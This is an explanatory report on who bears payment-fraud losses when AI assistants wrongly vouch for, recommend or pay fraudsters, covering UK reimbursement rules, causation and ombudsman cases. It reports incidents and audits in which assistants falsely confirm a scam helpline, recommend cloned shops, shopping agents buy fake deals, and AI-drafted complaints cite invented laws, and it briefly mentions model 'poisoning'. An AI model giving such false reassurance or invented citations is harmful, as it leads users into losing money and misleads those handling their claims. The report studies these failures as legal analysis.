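# Who should bear losses when AI assistants help fraud succeed

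## How payment fraud works and where an AI assistant comes in

Payment fraud is taking money from a person's bank account or card by deception. The criminal either gets into the account or persuades the account holder to send the money. People now ask AI assistants, meaning chatbots and AI search tools that answer questions, whether an offer, website or message is genuine. Some also use AI agents, which are assistants that can buy goods or move money for their users. When the assistant is wrong and the fraud succeeds, the loss may fall on the victim, a bank, or the AI company, meaning the firm that offers the assistant to the public, whether or not it built the underlying model. Who bears the loss depends a good deal on how the money moved.

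### One payment from first contact to cash-out

Investment scams make a good example because they cost victims more than any other kind. Most scams follow much the same steps, which *Consumer Protection* (Bagdoyan, 2026), testimony for the US Government Accountability Office, lists as contact, engagement and a request for payment.

Fraudsters usually contact victims on a platform that neither of them owns, such as a social network or a messaging service. According to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the British banks' trade association, 66 per cent of scams in which victims sent the money themselves began online, and another 17 per cent began by phone or text. Most of the online cases are small, and they account for only 32 per cent of the losses. UK Finance wants technology companies to help pay for fraud, and the report's foreword cites the 66 per cent figure but not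 the 32 per cent figure.

The fraudster then builds the victim's trust. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) divides the conversation into stages: trust-building, a hook (here, the investment story), a request, and finally the details of the account to pay into. The fraudster reveals the account last because it must be replaced once somebody reports it. Investment scams also tend to start with small payments, which look ordinary to a bank.

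Suppose the victim now decides to send £10,000. The victim opens the app of the sending bank, the payment firm that holds the victim's account, and enters the payee's name and account details. In the UK, a service called Confirmation of Payee compares that name with the one on the receiving account, and the bank may also show a warning. If the victim goes ahead, the bank sends the payment through a payment network, which connects the banks. Most British transfers use Faster Payments, which moves money in near real time, as Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) explains. In the United States, Zelle, which large banks own, plays a similar role. The money reaches the receiving bank, which holds the payee's account, moments later.

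That account usually belongs to a money mule, someone who receives stolen money and passes it on for the fraudster, sometimes knowingly and sometimes because a fake job offer or online romance drew them in. The money may then go to a second-generation mule account, which receives funds from another mule account rather than directly from a victim. This makes the trail harder to follow. Finally, someone withdraws the money as cash or converts it to cryptocurrency.

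Name checks work best against what UK Finance calls malicious redirection, in which the victim means to pay a solicitor or a builder and a criminal substitutes other account details. In a malicious payee scam, such as an investment scam, the money goes where the victim meant it to go, but the payee is a fraudster. Losses to malicious payee scams rose 35 per cent in 2025, to £437 million, about three quarters of what UK victims lost by sending money themselves. A bank can check that an account matches a name, but that does not show whether the person behind the name is honest, which is the question people take to an AI assistant.

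### Why the fraudster rarely pays

In principle, the victim could claim the money back from the fraudster, who owes it, but in practice the victim seldom learns who the fraudster is. The Home Office's *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029* (2026) puts fraud offences against individuals in England and Wales at over 4 million in the year to September 2025. Only 3,631 people were sentenced for fraud in the same period. That is more than 1,000 times as many offences as sentences, though this is not a true rate of punishment because one offender may have hundreds of victims. A fraud case takes more than 626 days to reach a charge, against 80 for the average case, and prosecutions have fallen by 56 per cent since 2015. Over two thirds of cases have an international element.

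*The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), testimony from the US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), describes the obstacles to enforcement abroad. To gather evidence in another country, the agency may have to hire foreign lawyers and ask a foreign court for help, which the court can refuse. Many countries will not enforce a judgment that involves civil penalties. A victim with £10,000 at stake can afford far less of this than a federal agency.

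If someone acts quickly, freezing stolen money is sometimes easier than catching the people who took it. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) reports that an FBI recovery team froze $679 million in 2025, out of more than $1.1 billion that criminals had tried to take in 3,900 cases. Those cases averaged more than $280,000 each, many times the loss in an ordinary scam, so the success rate is a poor guide to what a victim who has lost $10,000 can expect.

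The FTC has responded by pursuing American companies that unlawfully help foreign schemes reach their victims. In 2025 Paddle, a British payment processor with an American subsidiary, agreed to pay $5 million to settle the agency's allegations that it had collected payments for tech-support scammers operating from Cyprus. Courts and legislators must likewise choose who bears a victim's loss from among the parties a court can reach, and the victim bears it unless a rule shifts it to someone else. A firm that did not commit the fraud may pay the victim, which is called reimbursement, and may then recover some of that money from another firm, which is called contribution.

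### Authorised and unauthorised payments

Most payment law distinguishes payments by who gave the instruction to pay. An unauthorised payment is one that someone else makes from the account without authority, such as when a thief uses a stolen card or a hacker logs in and makes a transfer. In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, the fraudster deceives victims into sending the money themselves. It is called a "push" payment because the payer sends the money out of the account, whereas a shop that takes a card pulls the money in.

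Two frauds with the same deception and the same loss can be treated differently in law, depending on whether the customer or the fraudster makes the payment. For example, a caller may pretend to be from the bank's fraud department. If the customer reads out a one-time passcode and the caller uses it to spend on the customer's card, UK Finance counts the payment as unauthorised. If the customer instead moves the money to a "safe account" that the caller controls, the payment is authorised.

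Whether a payment counts as authorised matters a great deal to the victim. Banks in the UK and US generally have to refund unauthorised payments, and UK Finance expects banks to refund almost all cases of unauthorised card fraud. The traditional starting point for authorised payments was that the customer gave a valid instruction and the bank carried it out. The UK moved away from this in October 2024, when many APP victims gained a right to reimbursement. In the US, Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers, still protects mainly against unauthorised payments. Satyam and colleagues cite a US Senate investigation of the three largest banks behind Zelle, which in 2023 reimbursed APP victims 12 per cent of the time and victims of unauthorised payments 38 per cent of the time. The law would lead one to expect a gap, but the rate for unauthorised payments is surprisingly low, and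 it fell from 62 per cent in 2019.

The distinction also matters in practice. A thief who breaks into an account tends to leave signs, such as an unfamiliar device or a login at an odd hour. In APP fraud, the device, the password and the timing are all the customer's own, so the bank has much less evidence of fraud.

### Strict and fault-based liability

A rule that makes a firm pay must be based on some condition, such as strict liability, where the firm pays whether or not it was careless, or fault-based liability, where it pays only if it was careless. Under fault-based liability, the claimant normally has to prove that the firm was careless and that its carelessness caused the loss.

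The UK duty to reimburse APP victims is close to strict liability for banks. The sending bank must reimburse an eligible victim, the receiving bank owes half, and neither bank can use good fraud controls as a defence. A negligence claim against an AI company would instead be fault-based. The victim would have to show what the company should have done differently, perhaps in testing the assistant or warning users about its limits, and most of the evidence would be in the company's own files.

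Fault-based and strict liability differ most clearly when nobody was careless. A well-made assistant will still misjudge some fake firms, just as a well-run bank will let some fraudulent payments through. Fault-based liability leaves those losses with the victim, while strict liability moves them to a firm, which can spread the cost over all its customers. Legislators can also combine the two. A British bank's duty to reimburse victims applies even when the bank is not at fault, but a victim who was grossly negligent can lose the right to reimbursement.

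### Three ways an assistant can contribute to the loss

An assistant can recommend a fraudulent payee. The user asks an open question, such as where to find a good savings rate or cheap boots, and the answer names or links to a fraudster the user had never heard of. The assistant plays the same role as the social media advert in the scam described above, connecting a victim and a fraudster who might otherwise never have met.

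An assistant can also vouch for a payee when a user who has already been contacted by a fraudster asks whether the firm is genuine. A wrong answer may remove the user's last hesitation, when a correct one could have stopped the payment. But the user might have paid anyway, so it is harder to show that the assistant caused the loss than when it recommended the firm in the first place.

Finally, an AI agent can itself pay the fraudster. The agent then deals with the sending bank in the victim's place, so software receives the name checks and warnings that banks designed for a human reader. An assistant may play more than one of these roles in a single conversation. For example, a user might accept a recommendation, ask for reassurance about it and then tell the agent to buy.

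Criminals also use AI, and their use gets most of the attention. In *The AI Deception Machine*, testimony for the Consumer Federation of America, Winters (2026) describes cloned voices, invented photographs and fluent fake messages, and cites research from Columbia University that AI now generates half of all spam email. Help Net Security reports that the FBI linked AI to more than 22,000 complaints and nearly $893 million in losses in 2025, from investment scams, impersonation and tech-support fraud. This report covers assistants that the victim consulted or employed and that got the answer wrong, so it does not address whether AI makers should have prevented misuse by fraudsters.

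### Three example cases

In Case A, a person asks an AI assistant whether an investment firm is genuine, and the assistant says it is. The person then authorises an instant bank transfer of 10,000 (pounds in the UK, dollars in the US) to the firm, which is a fraud. The sum is ordinary for investment fraud. UK Finance recorded 14,893 investment scams in 2025 with losses of £221.5 million, or nearly £14,900 per case, and the FTC reports an average individual loss of over $10,000.

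Case B has the same sum and the same outcome, but an AI agent with access to the person's account sends the money. Neither of UK Finance's two definitions fits this well. The account holder did not send the money, as they would in APP fraud, and no outsider broke into the account, since the person had given the agent access. The case does not specify how much the person had told the agent to do. A court may well treat an instruction to pay this particular firm differently from an instruction to find somewhere sensible for some savings.

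In Case C, the assistant recommends and links to a cloned shop, a criminal's copy of a real retailer's website, and the person pays 180 by card for goods that never arrive. The person authorised the payment, but card payments have refund routes that bank transfers lack. If the criminal keeps the card details and uses them for other purchases, those later payments are unauthorised, so one visit to the site can produce both authorised and unauthorised losses. It isn't worth hiring a lawyer or an expert witness over 180, so a rule for Case C is of little use unless it is cheap to apply.

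### How much people lose

UK Finance puts UK losses in 2025 at £1.28 billion: £703.4 million from unauthorised payments and £576.4 million from authorised bank transfers. These figures cover confirmed cases that its member firms report and include money that banks later recovered. For the first half of 2026, Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) gives losses of £316 million from authorised transfers, up 22 per cent on a year earlier, and £343.5 million from unauthorised payments, down 2 per cent. The United States has no single official total, as Bagdoyan points out. Consumers reported losses of $15.9 billion to the FTC's database for 2025, across all kinds of fraud, and the agency estimates that losses for 2024, including unreported cases, could be as high as $195.9 billion. The FBI's 2025 figure of $20.87 billion covers internet crime, including data breaches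 and the hijacking of business email. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* attributes over $17.7 billion of that to cyber-enabled fraud. The FTC and FBI figures overlap, AARP notes, so adding them would count some losses twice.

These totals don't show how much people lost because an assistant misled them. UK Finance sorts APP cases by where they began (online, telecoms, email or other) and has no category for advice the victim took along the way. If someone saw a fake firm in a social media advert, asked a chatbot about it and then paid, the case would correctly be classed as online.

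## Establishing whether the assistant caused the loss

Before an AI company has to pay for a loss, someone must show what the assistant said, that the victim relied on it, and that the victim probably would not have made the payment otherwise. In claims against the AI company, courts also apply other tests, such as whether a criminal's later act breaks the link between the assistant's answer and the loss.

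The last point is usually the hardest to establish, especially in Case A, where the person may have decided to invest before asking the assistant. In Case C, the dispute is more likely to be about whether an ordinary search would also have led to the cloned shop.

### The evidence and who holds it

No single party has all the evidence.

| Evidence | Who holds it | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|
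| The conversation | The user (account history or a screenshot) and the AI company | What the user asked and what the assistant answered |
| The model version and the web pages behind the answer | The AI company | Where the mistake came from |
| Times and amounts of payments | The sending bank | Whether the answer came before the payment |
| Name-check results, warnings and the customer's responses | The sending bank | What else the person knew when paying |
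| Messages from the fraudster | The victim and the messaging service | How far the fraudster had already persuaded the victim |

Asking the assistant the same question again is a poor substitute for a record of the original conversation. Its answers vary between runs, and by then the company may have changed the model or the fraudster may have taken the website down. The wording of the question also matters, because someone who mentioned that the firm had promised 20 per cent a month gave the assistant more evidence of fraud than someone who typed only the firm's name.

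Timing can settle part of a claim. If the victim of an investment scam consulted the assistant after making a small first payment but before making a large one, the assistant's answer could have caused only the later loss.

The bank's warning can support either side. A customer who ignored a specific warning from the bank might also have ignored one from the assistant, or might have ignored the bank because the assistant had already vouched for the firm. Someone who saw the bank's warning, left the app to ask the assistant and then returned to pay has a much stronger case than someone who asked a week earlier. Proving the order of events requires records from both the bank and the AI company.

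### Reported incidents

The best-documented case, which the Canadian broadcaster CBC reported in May 2024, is that of Dave Gaudreau, a former member of Manitoba's legislature. He was having trouble moving his Facebook account to a new phone, and his wife found what appeared to be a Facebook support number online. He suspected a scam, so he pasted the number into Meta AI, the assistant in Facebook Messenger, and asked "is it a Facebook help line?" (Willison 2024, *Man caught in scam*). Facebook has no such line, but the assistant answered that the number "is indeed a legitimate Facebook support number".

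Gaudreau called, and the person who answered persuaded him to install an app. According to an article on the legal commentary site Mondaq, he became suspicious and hung up, but the fraudsters still used his PayPal account to buy a $500 Apple gift card. PayPal later refunded the money.

The evidence in this case is unusually good. Gaudreau kept a screenshot of the answer, which appears in heise online's *Meta AI directs Facebook users to fraudsters*, and he told CBC that after reading it "I had no reason to believe it wasn't" a real number. He had also doubted the number before he asked, so a correct answer would probably have stopped him. The link between the answer and the loss is less direct, because the answer led him to phone the fraudsters, who then carried out the fraud. The payment was also unauthorised, unlike the one in Case A.

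Alex Rivlin, who runs a property company in Las Vegas, had a similar experience in 2025. The Washington Post's *Google's AI pointed him to a customer service number* (2025) describes how he searched Google for the cruise line Royal Caribbean's phone number. He says he got the number he called from an AI Overview, one of the AI-written summaries Google shows with its search results. An impostor agreed on a price of $768 with him and took his card details. Two bogus charges appeared the next day, and Rivlin cancelled the card and had the charges reversed.

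The newspaper's columnist found Google and ChatGPT giving the same number for other cruise lines, which supports Rivlin's account. But the number was also on a web forum, and fraudsters were planting fake helplines in ordinary search results long before AI summaries existed, so Rivlin might well have found it without the AI Overview. The $768 figure has also changed meaning in retelling. AI Incident Database's *Google AI Overviews and ChatGPT Reportedly Cited Fraudulent Cruise Hotline* lists it as fraudulent charges, while in the original column it is the price Rivlin agreed to pay.

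Consumer NZ's *Google's AI told me a scam email was legit* (2025) is a first-hand account by a writer at the New Zealand consumer group. The writer's partner received an email warning that malware had infected her Android phone. When the writer searched for the sender's address, Google's AI Overview described it as "a legitimate sender address for security alerts from Google" and advised taking appropriate action. The writer knew that AI Overviews had a reputation for mistakes and emailed Google's press office, which confirmed that the address had nothing to do with the company. Nobody relied on the AI's answer or lost money.

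The cloned shops that Ask Silver, a free British scam-checking service, found in June 2026 are the closest match to Case C. Retail Gazette's *Scam warning as fake retailer websites appearing in ChatGPT search results* reports that when Ask Silver asked ChatGPT for popular Russell & Bromley bags, the answer listed products, prices and sources, and some of the links led to fake shops. Russell & Bromley, a shoe and handbag retailer, had gone into administration in January 2026 and no longer had its own website, an Ask Silver employee told the Guardian in remarks quoted in Landymore's *ChatGPT Caught Recommending “Products” That Are Just Scams*. Ask Silver also found clones of Dunelm, a homeware chain.

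This was Ask Silver's own test, so it shows what ChatGPT recommended but not that a customer lost money because of it. National Trading Standards' *‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers* puts the traffic from AI recommendations at hundreds of visitors a day. Android Authority's *ChatGPT was caught recommending fake scam stores* reports that people who ordered lost money, but it names no victim and gives no amount. To trace a loss to the assistant, an investigator would need a buyer's order and the conversation that led to it.

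The cause of the recommendations is also uncertain. National Trading Standards, which coordinates consumer protection enforcement in England and Wales, attributes them to criminals "poisoning" the models with malicious documents. Ask Silver's employee called that only a possibility. ChatGPT may instead have searched the web and found convincing copies of a shop whose real site had gone. The cause affects what the AI company should have done, because blocking a known fake site in live search results is probably easier than removing a bad document's influence on a trained model.

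Both people who lost money in these incidents got it back through a payment firm, and neither had made a bank transfer like the one in Case A.

### Whether people act on what assistants tell them

Experiments can show how readily people follow an assistant's advice, leaving aside those in which an AI plays the scammer.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments. In the first, 123 psychology students answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with an assistant. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the student's group. In the fifth, it disagreed with every student. After each conversation, the students saw the correct answer.

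In that fifth conversation, 95 per cent of students took the assistant's answer if all four of its earlier answers had been right, 80 per cent if half had been right, and 61 per cent if none had. In the second experiment, 128 students did the same task without seeing the correct answers, and the figures were 90, 88 and 89 per cent. Without that feedback, the assistant's earlier mistakes made little difference to whether students followed it.

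The students were unsure of their own answer to the fifth question, so some would have switched by chance. The researchers put that baseline at about 40 per cent in the first experiment. A third experiment, with 420 students, was a harder test because the assistant argued for the wrong answer to a final question that the student had answered correctly and felt 95 per cent sure about. Among students who had talked to the assistant without feedback, 38 per cent gave up their correct answer if it had been right before and 48 per cent if it had been wrong, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among those who had talked to it with feedback, 67 per cent gave up their answer if it had been right before and 21 per cent if it had been wrong. Across the whole experiment, the assistant persuaded 42 per cent of students in conversation and only 17 per cent with a single message stating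 the answer.

Someone asking about an investment firm is much like the students without feedback, because they may not learn the truth until the money is gone. But the students were answering questions with no money at stake, and the assistant was arguing against what they believed, whereas in Case A it confirms what the person hopes is true. The results are therefore better evidence of whether a correct warning would have changed the person's mind than of how much false reassurance adds.

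The experiments also give a reason to treat victims' testimony with care. Students in the second experiment rated the always-wrong assistant as less accurate than the always-right one, yet followed it just as often. Even a sincere statement from a victim about how much they trusted the assistant may therefore be a poor guide to whether they followed its advice.

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested 4,927 people, a sample representative of US adults. Participants read answers to search queries on topics such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. The same text was presented to some as an AI answer and to others as ordinary search results. They rated it on a seven-point scale for qualities such as accuracy and believability. On average, people trusted the AI version less. Adding reference links raised their trust, and raised it just as much when the links were broken or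 invented.

That finding matters for Case C because a link to a cloned shop may make the recommendation more convincing even if the user never checks it. People who trusted the AI answers more also clicked more and spent less time evaluating them. But Li and Aral measured opinions about public issues, and someone about to spend 10,000 may check more carefully.

A third study used actual scam judgements. In *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory*, Adnan, Manjunath and Khare (2026) built an AI scam detector and had 45 people assess its verdicts on a set of conversations, for 540 judgements in all. Participants at least partly agreed with 84.8 per cent of its "not scam" verdicts and fully agreed with 64.8 per cent.

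The study had no control group, so it can't show how many people would have reached the same view without the detector. The nearest comparison is a separate group of 100 people who judged 12 conversations unaided and recognised only 49.5 per cent of the harmless ones as harmless. The gap suggests that the detector's verdict reassured people. But the groups and the questions were different, and most of the verdicts may have been correct, in which case agreeing with them was sensible. Also, no one in the study had to decide whether to send money.

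The same caution applies to warnings. When the detector flagged a scam, 86.7 per cent of responses were safe actions. In the unaided group, 83 per cent said they would pause and verify in a risky situation. The questions differed, but many people would evidently have been careful without a warning.

### How often assistants clear scams and catch them

How well an assistant catches scams, and so prevents losses, depends heavily on what the user shows it. Adnan and colleagues tested several designs on 278 conversations, 128 of them scams. Their full detector caught 98.4 per cent of the scams and wrongly flagged 2.7 per cent of the harmless conversations. A single call to the underlying model, which is closer to what a chatbot user does, caught 94.5 per cent and wrongly flagged 6.7 per cent.

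A version that saw only the last six messages caught 60.9 per cent. On a set of long romance scams, with a median of 469 turns, it caught 48.2 per cent. Someone who pastes in only the latest message, or asks only about a company's name, may get a much less reliable answer than they would expect from the headline accuracy. An AI company could fairly raise this when the user left out the suspicious parts.

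AI assistants are weaker at shopping recommendations. In a November 2026 audit, the company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy about 151 brands. It collected 6,795 answers (Antipov, 2026, *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*). Risky shops appeared in 15 per cent of Perplexity's answers, 8 per cent of ChatGPT's and 4 per cent of Gemini's (Landymore, 2026, *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*). Of the answers that included a risky shop, 57 per cent recommended it, 34 per cent listed it without comment and 9 per cent warned against it.

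Those rates come from questions about brands, including small brands and regional websites, which produced more bad answers. They also count knockoff sellers, who may deliver something, as well as shops that take the money and send nothing. The share of all shopping questions that lead to a Case C loss is surely much lower.

Other tests measured weaknesses that a fraudster could exploit. ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (2026) describes a test by the marketing agency Fractl, which placed an invented company among five real competitors in simulated search results. Six of nine models recommended it in 94 to 100 per cent of runs. Only the newest, Claude Fable 5, consistently identified it as unverifiable and left it out. *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, covers 178 questions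 put to seven models. The phone numbers they gave did not match the company's own customer service page 36 per cent of the time. Most of the mismatched numbers may have been merely out of date, but both Gaudreau's and Rivlin's losses began with a wrong number.

AI agents can also make the purchase themselves. In *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, Manic (2026) ran nine models through 6,156 shopping trips with an obviously fake deal on offer. The models bought it 37 per cent of the time, though Claude Opus never did. The differences between models in all these tests help a claimant show that a better answer was possible.

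Audits like these can count wrong answers, but prevented losses rarely leave a record. A person who asks about a fake firm, gets a warning and closes the chat has no loss to report to a bank.

### The probability of causation

Nobody can replay one person's decision without the assistant's answer. What can be estimated is how often people in the same position pay with the answer and without it. Let p1 be the share who pay after the assistant reassures them, and p0 the share who would have paid anyway. The probability that the reassurance caused a particular payment is then

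(p1 − p0) / p1

Suppose 100 people ask an assistant about a fraudulent firm, the assistant reassures all of them, and 30 pay the firm. If 12 of them would have paid anyway, the answer caused the other 18 payments, so the probability of causation is 18 out of 30, or 60 per cent. If the answer had been more guarded and only 20 people had paid, including the same 12, it would have caused 8 of the 20 payments, or 40 per cent.

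Civil courts usually ask whether something is more likely than not, meaning a probability above 50 per cent. Nobody can tell which victims the answer affected, so every victim in a case gets the same result. In the first case all 30 victims pass the test and recover 10,000 each. The company pays 300,000, although its assistant caused only 180,000 of the losses. In the second case all 20 victims fail and receive nothing, although the assistant caused 80,000 of the losses.

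The company becomes liable only when reassurance more than doubles the share who pay. If 12 per cent pay without reassurance (p0), the company owes nothing when 24 per cent pay with it (p1) and the full loss when 25 per cent do. Paying each victim in proportion to the probability that the assistant caused the loss would avoid that jump. Victims would get 6,000 each in the first case and 4,000 in the second, and the company's total payments would equal the harm it caused. But people who would have lost the money anyway would receive something, and those whom the answer misled would get thousands less than they lost.

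The formula assumes that reassurance never deters someone who would otherwise have paid. If it occasionally does, the true probability is higher than the formula gives, so the result is best read as a minimum.

A bigger difficulty is deciding what "anyway" means. The 12 per cent above is the share who would have paid without consulting the assistant. If the assistant should have recognised the fraud, the better comparison is with people who received a correct warning. Suppose 3 per cent of them would still have paid. The probability of causation then rises to 90 per cent in the first case and 85 per cent in the second, so the victims who previously got nothing now recover in full. If a good assistant could only have said that it couldn't verify the firm, p0 lies between 3 and 12 per cent. Whether the assistant caused the loss therefore can't be settled until someone decides what it ought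 to have said.

An assistant can also cause some losses while reducing the total. Using the same invented figures, suppose 1,000 people are considering fraudulent firms, and 120 of them would pay without an assistant. If an assistant correctly warns 900 and wrongly reassures 100, 27 people in the first group and 30 in the second pay, for a total of 57. The assistant has more than halved the losses, but it has caused 18 of the 30 payments in the second group, since only 12 of those people would have paid without it. The help it gave others does not compensate those 18 people, though a legislator deciding how much liability to impose would want to know both the overall reduction and the number of losses the assistant caused.

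Real values for p1 and p0 are hard to find. None of the three trust studies measured whether anyone paid. A bank and an AI company could estimate p1 by matching their records, but p0 is harder to estimate because people who consult an assistant differ from those who don't. They may be more careful or may have noticed something wrong.

For a single claim, the facts of the case can be better evidence of causation than an average. Gaudreau already suspected the number and asked one direct question about it, so he probably would not have called without the false confirmation. A person who had already sent the same firm three payments and dismissed a warning from the bank before opening the chatbot would probably have sent a fourth whatever the assistant said.

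## Claiming from banks in the United Kingdom

In the UK, a victim who made a bank transfer can often recover the money without proving anything about the assistant, because the sending bank must reimburse eligible victims whatever led them to trust the fraudster. The assistant's answer matters if the bank says the victim was careless, or if the reimbursement rules don't cover the payment and the victim has to argue that the bank should have stopped it.

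### Payments and victims covered

The duty to reimburse comes from *Specific Direction 20 (July 2024)*, an order from the Payment Systems Regulator, which oversees British payment networks. It applies to payments made on or after 7 October 2024. The regulator's *Specific Requirement 1 (July 2024)* sets the detailed conditions. The money must have moved through Faster Payments from the victim's UK account to another UK account that the victim does not control. It must also have gone to someone the victim did not mean to pay, or for a purpose the victim did not intend. Case A qualifies because the person meant to buy an investment that did not exist.

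Individuals can claim, as can charities with an annual income below £1 million and businesses with fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million. Accounts at credit unions, municipal banks and national savings banks are not covered. The Bank of England applies similar rules to CHAPS, the network for large same-day transfers.

### From report to refund

The victim must claim from the sending bank within 13 months of the last payment in the scam. The bank then has five business days to decide. It can pause this period while it waits for information, for example from the victim or the receiving bank, but it must close the claim by the 35th business day and explain its decision in writing. It may deduct an excess of up to £100 from each claim, and it need not pay more than £85,000. Once it has paid, it can collect half from the receiving bank.

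The 13-month limit is a problem for victims of investment scams, who often discover the fraud late. An assistant could delay discovery further by telling a victim who asks about a slow withdrawal that such delays are normal, while the deadline keeps running. A bank can still pay a late claim voluntarily, but it can't recover half from the receiving bank.

The rules divide the £10,000 in Case A as follows.

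| What happens | Victim bears | Sending bank bears | Receiving bank bears | AI company bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank pays and deducts the £100 excess | £100 | £4,950 | £4,950 | £0 |
| The bank pays and waives the excess | £0 | £5,050 | £4,950 | £0 |
| The victim is vulnerable, so the bank can't deduct an excess | £0 | £5,000 | £5,000 | £0 |
| The bank refuses, and the ombudsman later orders a full refund | £0 | £10,000 | £0 | £0 |
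| The bank refuses, and the victim gives up | £10,000 | £0 | £0 | £0 |

A sending bank that waives the excess bears its full cost, because the receiving bank may still take £50 off its own share of the refund. That may help explain why 14 of the 21 firms for which Frontier Economics had data charge the excess. If an ombudsman or court orders a refund after the sending bank has closed the claim, the receiving bank owes nothing towards it. Wrongly refusing a claim can therefore double the sending bank's cost, which gives it a reason to accept borderline claims.

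If the receiving bank freezes some of the money after the victim has been refunded, the two banks share it equally until each has recovered what it paid. Anything left goes to the victim. In the first row of the table, the victim would get back the last £100 if the bank froze the full sum.

Few claims exceed the £85,000 cap. In the first year, 108 claims in Frontier Economics' sample did so, or 0.07 per cent of reimbursable claims. Banks voluntarily paid 36 per cent of the £8.2 million above the cap. The number of claims over the cap may grow as older investment scams come to light.

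### Payments the rules leave out

| Payment | Why the duty doesn't apply | What the victim can try |
|---|---|---|
| Card payment | It doesn't go through Faster Payments | Chargeback or, for credit cards, section 75 |
| International transfer | The receiving account is outside the UK | A complaint that the bank should have intervened |
| Transfer to the victim's own account | The victim controls the receiving account | The same complaint |
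| Payment to a crypto exchange | The victim usually holds the account there, and some exchanges say the rules don't cover them | The same complaint |
| Civil dispute | The seller was genuine, and the disagreement is about quality, delivery or terms | A claim against the seller |

These exclusions can decide Case A. Suppose the fake firm tells the victim to open a crypto account, move the £10,000 there and send it on. The bank transfer goes to the victim's own account, so the victim gets nothing under the rules. Some victims argue that they never really controlled the account because the fraudster was directing them. Banks and crypto firms told Frontier Economics that they disagree with each other about such cases.

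The line between a scam and a civil dispute is also uncertain. A failed investment is not necessarily a fraud, even if the firm behind it had a poor record. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 5677031*, a customer had put money into a trading firm. International regulators later issued a warning about the firm, and its broker lost its licence. The ombudsman did not accept that this proved the firm had set out to defraud people. Banks differ widely here too. In Frontier Economics' data, five firms rejected 20 per cent of claims by value as civil disputes, while others rejected 2 per cent or less.

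### Complaints to the ombudsman

The Financial Ombudsman Service settles disputes between consumers and financial firms, and it can look beyond the reimbursement rules. Its decision *DRN 4973390* cites the Supreme Court's judgment in Philipp v Barclays Bank for the legal starting point that a bank should carry out its customer's payment instructions. The service then considers whether the bank should have done more to protect the customer and whether the customer did enough to protect themselves. In *DRN 6009715*, an ombudsman provisionally upheld part of a complaint even though the reimbursement rules did not apply.

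A victim who complains this way usually has to show that a warning or phone call from the bank would have prevented the loss, and an assistant's reassurance can make that harder to show. In *DRN 5677031*, the ombudsman thought a call from Revolut would have changed nothing, because the customer could have answered that he had researched the firm and visited the headquarters of a linked company. In *DRN 5866563*, the customer had paid despite several warnings from his other banks, and the ombudsman concluded that more questions would not have stopped him.

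A bank could apply the same reasoning to someone whom a chatbot had convinced. The transcript that supports a claim against the AI company would then weaken the complaint against the bank, although the bank can't make this argument under the reimbursement rules.

Victims who use an AI assistant to write their complaint should check the draft, because the ombudsman has warned that AI-written complaints often cite invented laws and rulings, which delays cases (Lipson, *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'*).

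### Card payments and Case C

Chargeback is one of two main routes to a refund for a card customer whose goods never arrive. It is a procedure in the rules of card networks such as Visa and Mastercard. The customer's bank takes the payment back from the bank that processed it for the shop, and that bank then tries to recover the money from the shop. Customers can use chargeback for debit and credit card payments, usually within 120 days, but it isn't a legal right, and the shop's side can contest it.

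Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 creates a legal right that covers only credit cards. It makes the card issuer liable alongside the seller for a breach of contract or misrepresentation if the item cost more than £100 and no more than £30,000. There must also be a direct link between the issuer and the seller, which a marketplace or payment intermediary can break.

In Case C the person paid £180 to a cloned shop. If they bought one pair of boots by credit card, they can claim through chargeback or section 75. If they bought two pairs at £90 each, neither pair passes section 75's £100 threshold, so only chargeback is available. Either way the person should normally get the full £180 back. With a chargeback, the loss falls on the shop's bank if the criminal has already emptied the account, while under section 75 it stays with the card issuer. The AI company pays nothing, although its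 assistant supplied the link, because how the customer found the shop doesn't affect either kind of claim.

A bank transfer would have been much worse for this person. The scam would have qualified for reimbursement, but a bank that deducted the £100 excess would have returned only £80.

Chargeback does not help everyone who pays by card. In *DRN 5703234*, a customer used a debit card to put money into his own crypto account, then lost it to a scam. The ombudsman thought a chargeback would have failed because the card payments had funded that account as intended.

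### The care a victim must take

The bank's main ground for refusing an honest victim whose payment qualifies is the consumer standard of caution. The Payment Systems Regulator's *The Consumer Standard of Caution Exception* (2023) lists four things a bank may expect of a customer:

- having regard to any intervention by the bank or by an authority such as the police;
- reporting the scam promptly after learning of it or suspecting it;
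- answering the bank's reasonable requests for information;
- agreeing to a police report.

A bank can refuse only if it proves that the customer failed to do one of these through gross negligence. The regulator's *The Consumer Standard of Caution Exception Guidance* (2023) interprets gross negligence as a "significant degree of carelessness", which is harder to establish than ordinary negligence. It also tells banks not to add further duties in their contracts.

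A customer has no duty to research a payee. Someone who checked the investment firm only with a chatbot meets the standard as fully as someone who researched it for a week, provided that both took account of the bank's warnings. Paying after a chatbot advised against it does not breach the first duty, because only warnings from the bank or an authority count as interventions. But a chatbot's warning after the payment could show that the victim already suspected a scam and should have told the bank sooner.

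The bank's warnings must be specific to the customer, the scam and the transaction, and must make clear how likely fraud is. A standard message that appears with most payments of the same type isn't enough.

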